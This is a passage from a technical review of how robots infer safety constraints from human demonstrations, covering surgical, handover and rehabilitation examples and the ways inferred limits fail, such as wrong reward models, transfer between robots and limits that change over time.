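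A robot can learn an unsafe limit from safe demonstrations if its training data leave out relevant differences between patients. Suppose a surgeon always stops cutting 3 mm before a vessel. In one patient, the vessel is 20 mm from a visible landmark, so she stops at 17 mm. In another, it is 15 mm away, so she stops at 12 mm. A learner that records only the distance from the landmark will mark everything up to 17 mm as safe, which would let the robot cut through the second patient's vessel. If the learner also recorded each vessel's position, both demonstrations would show the same 3 mm clearance.

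Surgeons can give demonstrations on the patient's own tissue just before the robot needs them. Mühlbauer, Piacentino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations*, had users mark a few points on practice material with a da Vinci instrument. A program joined the points into a smooth path, and the handles pulled the user's hand towards it during the cut. The pull was strongest near the marked points and faded to nothing if the user moved far enough away.

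Ten people, eight of them medical students, tried the system. The average error in the length of the cut fell from 1.1 to 0.7 mm, and the time taken didn't change significantly. The system learns only a path to follow, but a surgeon could mark the edge of a forbidden region in the same way, much as the coffee study's participants showed the robot what was too close.

A surgeon can't touch the edge of a structure buried under fat. She may know from a scan or from anatomy roughly where an artery runs, and cut more slowly as she approaches it. If the camera image looks the same on both sides of the safe limit, the recording shows that she slowed down but not why.

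Skilled surgeons also work close to what they must not damage. This gives a learner useful examples near the limit but leaves little room for error. If a surgeon passes 1 mm from a vessel, PUCL's distance threshold d_r must be 1 mm or less to be safe, and camera errors could easily be larger. Too much caution is also a problem. If the avoided region had 2.4 times the area of the forbidden one, as in PUCL's obstacle test, a 5 mm no-go radius around a vessel would grow to 7.7 mm, and the robot might be unable to reach a tumour 6 mm from the vessel's centre.

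Some surgical limits apply only for part of an operation. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must cut the artery that supplies it, but only after closing the artery with clips. Every complete demonstration therefore includes the cut, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard a rule against cutting the artery unless the state recorded whether the clips were in place.

### Inverse learning in surgery so far

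Three queries on the preprint server arXiv and one on the medical database PubMed found no study that used inverse constrained reinforcement learning to infer a surgical constraint, though such a small search may have missed some. The closest studies it found were Lee and colleagues' test on gauze and Kawaharazuka and colleagues' exercise in a training box. Neither used inverse reinforcement learning or involved tissue.

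*Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* uses IRL to infer a reward from demonstrations of steering instruments through blood vessels to remove a clot. It describes this as the first known work to do so for navigation inside blood vessels. *DINO-CVA* (2025) describes the use of IRL in navigation and in planning a catheter's path before an operation. *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond* uses IRL to recover a reward from recordings made in a simulator for trainees learning keyhole surgery on joints.

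Most constraint inference methods handle imperfect demonstrations badly. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a reward from a small number of imperfect demonstrations ranked by quality, and tests the resulting policy on a physical task that imitates cutting or sealing tissue with heat.

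Constraint inference usually has to assume a known reward, which these learned rewards could supply, but a reward learned from careful surgeons already includes some of their caution. If it gives low scores to paths near a vessel, the surgeon's detour no longer scores worse than the direct path, so it gives the learner no evidence of a constraint. Surgeons could avoid this problem by following the two-stage design of Scobee and Sastry's walking test and working on two practice models, one with a marked vessel and one without. Comparing their cuts would show how much room they leave around the vessel, without putting a patient at risk.

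## Where learned constraints fail across the cases

The table compares twelve of the systems described so far by what the program learned from data and what the designers fixed in advance.

| Case | Who demonstrated | What the program learned | What people set by hand | People in the tests | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking around an obstacle | 16 volunteers | Reward, then forbidden floor cells | Grid, stopping threshold | Demonstrators only, no robot | Cells that matched the obstacle |
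| Simulated arm among obstacles | A trained agent | Forbidden regions, a speed limit | Reward, distance threshold | None | Unsafe rate, overlap with the true limit |
| Pouring and shelving a hammer | People on video | Distances and angles | Types of constraint | Demonstrators only | Clearance error, success in five trials |
| Predicting assembly steps | Students | Reward | Features, possible orders | 10 to 19 per study | Correct predictions, waiting time |
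| Holding a container for assembly | Two people | Which block comes next | 0.35 m clearance | 5 | Task time, collisions |
| Taking screws from a palm | Nobody | How to approach the hand | 50 N limit, energy cap | 12 | Contact force |
| Turning a jointed object | Three people | Cost weights, joint limits | Form of the cost, threshold | 3, with the robot still | Prediction error |
| Serving coffee | 12 people | Boundary from labelled examples, imitation policy | Filter settings | 12 | Ratings |
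| Dressing an arm | Nobody | Policy, force prediction | 5.4 N limit | 10 in the main study | Arm coverage, force, comfort |
| Tuning a prosthetic knee | Published walking data | Reward weights | Angle limit | None | Number of updates |
| Picking up needles and gauze | A simulator's recorded runs | Motion model, demonstrated region | No-go zones, distances | None | Collisions, completed tasks |
| Holding thread for a surgeon | One person | Imitation policy | No stated limit | One surgeon | Completed stitches |

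Only four of these programs inferred a limit from unlabelled behaviour: those for walking, the simulated arm, pouring and shelving, and the jointed object. None of the researchers report using one of these limits on a moving robot with a person in reach. People did work close to a moving robot in the tests with the container, the palm, the coffee, the sleeve and the thread, but preset limits, human-labelled examples or the surgeon's own attention protected them. Most of what researchers know about how inferred limits fail therefore comes from theory and simulation.

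### A wrong reward leads to a false limit

Suppose the colleague who passes the wrench has no rule about faces and swings it low because reaching high hurts her shoulder. The short route past the face has a penalty of 4 for distance and 5 for effort, while the long one has 6 for distance and 1 for effort. The totals are 9 and 7, so under Scobee and Sastry's model of how people choose, she takes the long route 88% of the time. A learner whose model of her includes only distance would predict 12%.

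There is a 28% chance that she takes the long route in all ten recorded handovers, which leads the learner to forbid the short one. If the short route takes her 8 units of effort instead of 5, that chance rises to 94%. At that level of effort, there is still about a 50% chance that a hundred recordings would all show the long route, so collecting more data of the same kind does little to correct the error.

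The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the rule about faces is real, but the learner wrongly assigns an effort penalty of 8 to reaching high. It then predicts that she would use the short route in only 0.7% of handovers even without a rule. The absence of that route from the recordings is no longer surprising, so the learner does not infer the rule.

| Real reason for the detour | Learner assumes distance only | Learner assumes distance and effort |
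|---|---|---|
| She avoids the face | Finds the real limit | Misses the real limit |
| She spares her shoulder | Finds a false limit | Correctly finds no limit |

The recordings are the same for both reasons, so the result in each column is also the same. This is a failure of identifiability, because the data fit both explanations.

In an additional test of their method, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a much smaller error by replacing the exact reward with a neural network trained to reproduce it. The table shows how many steps in a 1,000-step episode broke the true constraint, averaged over ten training runs.

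| Simulated robot and limit | Exact reward | Learned reward | Learned reward, slopes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Violations rose to between about two and six times the original number. The method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which depend on the reward's slopes, or how the reward changes when a movement changes slightly. A network can predict the reward's values well and still get the slopes wrong. For the last column, the researchers also trained the network on the true slopes. This helped with all five robots, but nobody knows the true slopes for a task like a nurse turning a patient.

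Another approach is to learn the reward and the constraint together. Jang and colleagues did this for their tray-carrying robot by treating whatever the task doesn't explain as the constraint. They report task-success rates up to 72% higher than those of the next best method in simulated tests under new conditions.

The designer still decides which features can belong to the task. If distance is the only one, the effect of the colleague's sore shoulder ends up in the constraint. If effort is also included, a real rule about faces can end up in the task reward, because the method makes that part as large as it can. Choosing the possible features is easier than guessing the reward itself, but a wrong choice still leads to a wrong constraint.

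### Several tasks with the same limit

A second task can distinguish between two explanations that fit the first task equally well. An engineer who suspects that a colleague is only sparing her shoulder could move the tool rack so that the route past the face becomes the comfortable one. Suppose that route now has a penalty of 4 for distance and 1 for effort, a total of 5, while the way around has penalties of 6 and 5, a total of 11. If the colleague only wanted to spare her shoulder, she would go around the face about once in 400 handovers. If she goes around on the first try, her shoulder is no longer a good explanation.

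In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into an algorithm. Their example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They assume that the reward for each task is known and that all tasks share the same constraint. Like Anwar and colleagues' method, the algorithm alternates between training policies and updating the constraint, but it trains one policy per task and searches for the constraint that most penalises these policies as a group relative to the demonstrators.

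Researchers tested a constraint-learning program on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze with invisible walls. The robot had ten tasks, with various starting points and goals. Given demonstrations of one task, the program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. When the program learned from all ten tasks at once, it roughly recovered the real walls. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the real walls, so the test didn't include human error.

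Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves, that means 648 demonstrators, each of whom could get more reward without the constraint. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and argue that a robot needs to know the constraint only in places where its reward might lead it.

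Pooling recordings from different tasks fails if the tasks don't share the same limit. A worker may keep a knife 40 cm from a colleague's face but bring a sponge within 10 cm. If the state doesn't include which object she is holding, the constraint learned from the pooled recordings will also allow the knife within 10 cm.

In a clinic or a factory, the goals behind the recordings may be unknown as well as different. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) addresses this case by having people compare two recorded runs and indicate which they prefer. Each person's score for a run combines a personal part with a large penalty K for unsafe steps, and the penalty is the same for everyone. If K is more than twice the number of steps in a run multiplied by the largest personal reward per step, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. For runs of 50 steps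 with personal rewards of at most 1 per step, K has to exceed 100.

A reward learned from all these comparisons will then rank safe runs above unsafe ones, but it can also reflect the majority's personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that one group can determine the entire ranking if its share of the data is large enough. The required share is between half and nearly all, depending on how far apart the group ranks the disputed runs. In a simulated test where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still favoured safety but overvalued that group's preferred speed.

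Their remedy is to learn a set of skills from the comparisons and let the robot combine those skills for a new task, instead of adding the learned reward to the new task's reward. They report far fewer safety violations in simulation. The method assumes that people agree on what is unsafe, but participants in the coffee study wanted different amounts of room.

### Forbidden or merely unneeded

A region that no demonstration enters may be dangerous, or nobody may have had a reason to go there. Every constraint inference method needs a rule for such regions. In the wrench recordings, the colleague always takes a route with a reward of −6. Three other routes never appear: one that passes the worker's face (−4), one that swings wide over an empty bench (−9), and the dangerous one behind the worker's back (−12).

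| Rule for undemonstrated routes | Past the face | Over the empty bench | Behind the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid as little as possible | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mark only better-paying paths as unsafe | Marked unsafe | No label | No label |
| Correct answer | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm uses the first rule and wrongly allows the route behind the back. The second rule, from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), wrongly forbids the bench. But it doesn't require anyone to know what the demonstrators wanted, so it avoids the problem with the sore shoulder.

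The second rule works because the expected cost of a random mixture of behaviours is the weighted average of their expected costs. If two demonstrators' behaviours have expected costs of 0.2 and 0.4, a robot that chooses between them with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.3. So if both demonstrators stay within a bound, any mixture of them does too. Lindner and colleagues describe behaviour by its average features and accept a new policy if such a mixture could produce the same averages.

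The safety of this rule depends on the features. If half the demonstrations pass 40 cm to the left of the worker's head and half pass 40 cm to the right, their average sideways position is zero, the same as for a path straight into his face. The designer therefore needs a feature that measures the danger directly, such as time spent within 30 cm of the head.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can't generalise and may perform very badly on a new task. That is a serious drawback in a workshop whose layout changes every week. It matters less for a robot that repeats a few approved exercises with a patient, because an unfamiliar movement is then a good reason to stop and ask the therapist.

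Zhang and colleagues use the third rule to generate their artificial unsafe examples. Each example varies a 24-step section of a demonstration so that its predicted reward, including what the robot could still collect afterwards, is higher than the original's. They prove that such a variation must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is perfect and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds in practice, and the predictions are least reliable far from the demonstrations, where the labels matter most.

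They compared the method with an earlier one that also learns from fixed recordings but needs some recordings of behavior that may be unsafe. A planner then used each learned constraint to cross four simulated mazes. The table shows the share of steps that broke the true constraint, including results for a planner that was given the true constraint.

| Maze | True constraint | Zhang and colleagues | Earlier method |
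|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Some violations came from the controller cutting corners rather than from errors in the learned constraint. In the disk maze, though, the planner that knew the true constraint never violated it, so the 8% of steps inside a forbidden region reflects errors in what was learned. The method cut violations by about 40% to 75% without any recordings of unsafe behavior, but one step in 12 inside a forbidden region is still far too many for a robot near a person.

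The researchers also marked the highest-scoring 15% of each maze map as forbidden, a share that an engineer in a factory would have to guess. For the walking robots, the constraint came only from safe recordings, but the final policies also learned from recordings that could include violations.

### A limit that fits one robot and not another

A learned limit can be correct for the demonstrator and wrong for the robot that uses it. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They distinguish the failure set, the states where the harm has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which the harm is unavoidable. They show that constraint inference recovers the tube.

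For a hand moving straight at a face, the tube follows from the braking distance, which is v²/(2a) at speed v and maximum deceleration a. If a person can slow her hand at 10 m/s², a hand moving at 1 m/s cannot avoid contact once it is within 5 cm of the face. For a heavy robot arm that brakes at 2 m/s², that distance is 25 cm at the same speed. The person and the robot arm therefore have different tubes, even though they have the same failure set, which is contact with the face.

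Demonstrations can't show whether a constraint forbids only touching the face or also forbids the states from which touching it is unavoidable (the larger set, called the tube). A demonstrator who never touches the face never enters those states anyway, so forbidding them leaves her best behaviour unchanged and the recordings look the same under either constraint. The proof that the learner finds exactly the tube assumes a perfect learning algorithm and a demonstrator who visits each safe state at least occasionally. Using several tasks makes the second assumption more realistic.

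Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed them by up to 0.6 units of speed along each axis. Both cars rolled forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car could change this by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it forward. Its tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. The other car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could barely reverse, and it also turned more slowly. Its tube extended well beyond the obstacle. Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned a region for each car from about 200 demonstrations, and each region resembled that car's tube.

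The effect of transferring a learned constraint to another robot depends on which robot is more agile. If a light arm that could stop in 5 cm uses a constraint learned from the heavy arm's demonstrations, it will keep the heavy arm's 25 cm distance at full speed, which wastes space. If the heavy arm uses a constraint learned from a very agile demonstrator, Qadri and colleagues expect no excess caution, because the learned region is almost the same as the failure set. The heavy arm's planner then adds that arm's braking distance.

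This assumes that the planner looks ahead with a model of the arm's own brakes. A filter that checks only the current state would be unsafe. When the heavy arm is 10 cm from the face and moving toward it at 1 m/s, it is outside the 5 cm region learned from the person but can no longer stop in time. Industrial arms often need more distance to stop than the people they learn from.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recording demonstrators with different abilities, learning a constraint from each and forbidding only the states that every constraint rules out. In the braking example, only the 5 cm region would stay forbidden, and adding a more agile demonstrator would shrink that region further towards contact. They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how a particular robot moves. They haven't tested either idea.

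### Catastrophe or inconvenience

Demonstrations in which a person avoids both scratching a table and breaking someone's finger may not show which is worse. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) cites the case of a chess robot that broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent in Moscow in 2022. Such a robot should treat knocking over a pawn very differently from trapping a finger. The paper proposes using the extra care people take when something terrible could happen, a signal that ordinary IRL ignores.

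In the model, the demonstrator chooses a direction and a level of carefulness c. A move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each additional level halves the chance of a slip but deducts a fixed number of points. If each level deducts 1 point and each slip loses P points, raising the level from c − 1 to c is worthwhile only if P is greater than 2^c. The chosen level therefore shows roughly how large P is.

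| Chosen level of carefulness | Implied loss from a slip |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 16 points |
| 6 | 64 to 128 points |
| 9 | 512 to 1,024 points |

The original wrench recordings lacked this information, so they couldn't show whether the colleague would give up 2 points or 2,000 to avoid the face. However, a demonstrator who chooses the highest level shows only a lower bound on the loss, which is 16,384 points with 14 levels. The method also gives a penalty, not a constraint, so an engineer would still have to decide how large a penalty should count as a hard limit.

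Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. From 100 computer-generated runs with 14 levels of carefulness, their program inferred a severe penalty for falling. A standard IRL method that didn't account for carefulness greatly underestimated the penalty, even with 10,000 runs. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because moves never went wrong in the standard method's version of the grid. The new program also capped rewards at 1,000 and had no other term to keep them small, so the size of its penalty may partly reflect the cap.

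One of the researchers then played ten rounds himself, holding down an arrow key for longer to move more carefully. The program again inferred a severe penalty, but its estimates varied considerably. The study involved no robot and no second person.

A worker handing over a wrench has no key to press to record that they are being careful. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed as a substitute, but people also slow down for other reasons. A surgeon may slow down because an artery is near or because the light is poor, and a worker may slow down because a shift is ending. If a learner treats every slow movement as a sign that the person fears catastrophe, the robot would avoid awkward places as strictly as dangerous ones.

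### What a confidence level covers

Some methods attach a confidence level to the constraints they learn. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that takes demonstrations and a confidence level set by the user, such as 95%. The method aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one, and it indicates when there are too few demonstrations to do so. This requirement does not limit how much stricter the learned constraint can be, so a constraint that forbids the entire workspace would also meet it.

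Uncertainty-aware methods deal with two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in how the world responds, such as whether the worker leans forward during a handover. A robot can handle this by planning for bad outcomes as well as average ones. The second is ignorance about situations missing from the recordings, which more data could reduce. A robot can handle this by being more cautious in situations the recordings cover poorly. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods are meant to lower the risk of constraint violations but still need data from trial policies.

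This kind of confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample. It holds only if the method's assumptions are true, such as that the reward is right and the demonstrations are safe. When an assumption is false, the method can give high confidence to a wrong limit. In the case of the colleague with the sore shoulder, after ten handovers by the long route, the learner that considers only distance calculates that the recordings are about 1.7 billion times as likely with the false limit as without it. If an engineer thinks the assumed reward has an 80% chance of being right, a limit with 95% confidence may have only a 76% chance of being adequate.

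The guarantees in these papers also cover different things. Lindner and colleagues give a confidence level for the error from estimating each demonstrator's averages with a limited number of recordings, but this doesn't cover a missing feature. Chou and colleagues guarantee that certain states are forbidden, with no probability attached, provided that the demonstrator is as close to optimal as they assume.

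Kim and colleagues guarantee safety on average over future tasks of the same kind as those in the training data, so a robot can meet the guarantee and still be unsafe in a rare task. The guarantee also requires many training tasks. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and an error of up to a tenth of a task's maximum cost, their formula gives about 4,000 tasks, ignoring a constant factor, but their maze experiment had only ten.

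These figures are not comparable to the hourly failure rates in machine safety standards. If 20 factories each train a robot to 95% confidence, one of the 20 robots may have an inadequate constraint, and that robot will make the same mistake whenever a handover involves a situation the constraint fails to cover.

### People who move and limits that change

The worker stands still in most of these examples. If he can move, the region where harm is unavoidable depends on his movement as well as on the robot's brakes. The worker's walking made up more than half of the separation distance calculated earlier, and demonstrations with people who stood still wouldn't show that part.

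If any contact counts as failure and the worker can walk faster than the arm can retreat, he can eventually reach it from anywhere in the cell, so no position is safe. Separation monitoring avoids this by requiring only that the arm has stopped before he arrives. A learner similarly needs to distinguish a moving arm hitting a person from a person touching a stationary arm, so its state needs to include the speeds of both the arm and the person.

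In a simulated test close to this situation, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints in traffic with defensive drivers and then used them among aggressive ones. They report that learned constraints can transfer safely to new environments. The result is encouraging for limits on averages over a journey. It is weaker evidence about a single handover in which a startled worker throws up an arm, because the simulated drivers followed programmed styles.

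Limits that change over time are harder still. Kim, Qadri, Zhang and their colleagues all kept the true constraint fixed from the first demonstration to the last test. Treating each week of a patient's recovery as a separate task wouldn't help, because a constraint learned from the pooled tasks would again permit whatever she could do on her best day.

New demonstrations can show that a limit has become stricter only by no longer including movements that the old limit allowed. Suppose a therapist used to raise a patient's arm above 90° in 30% of exercises, but stops because a flare-up has made the movement painful. Even if nothing had changed, there would be a 34% chance of seeing three exercises in a row without the movement, and it takes nine for that chance to fall below 5%. A robot that waited for this evidence would work to the old limit for all nine exercises, unless the therapist told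 it to stop.
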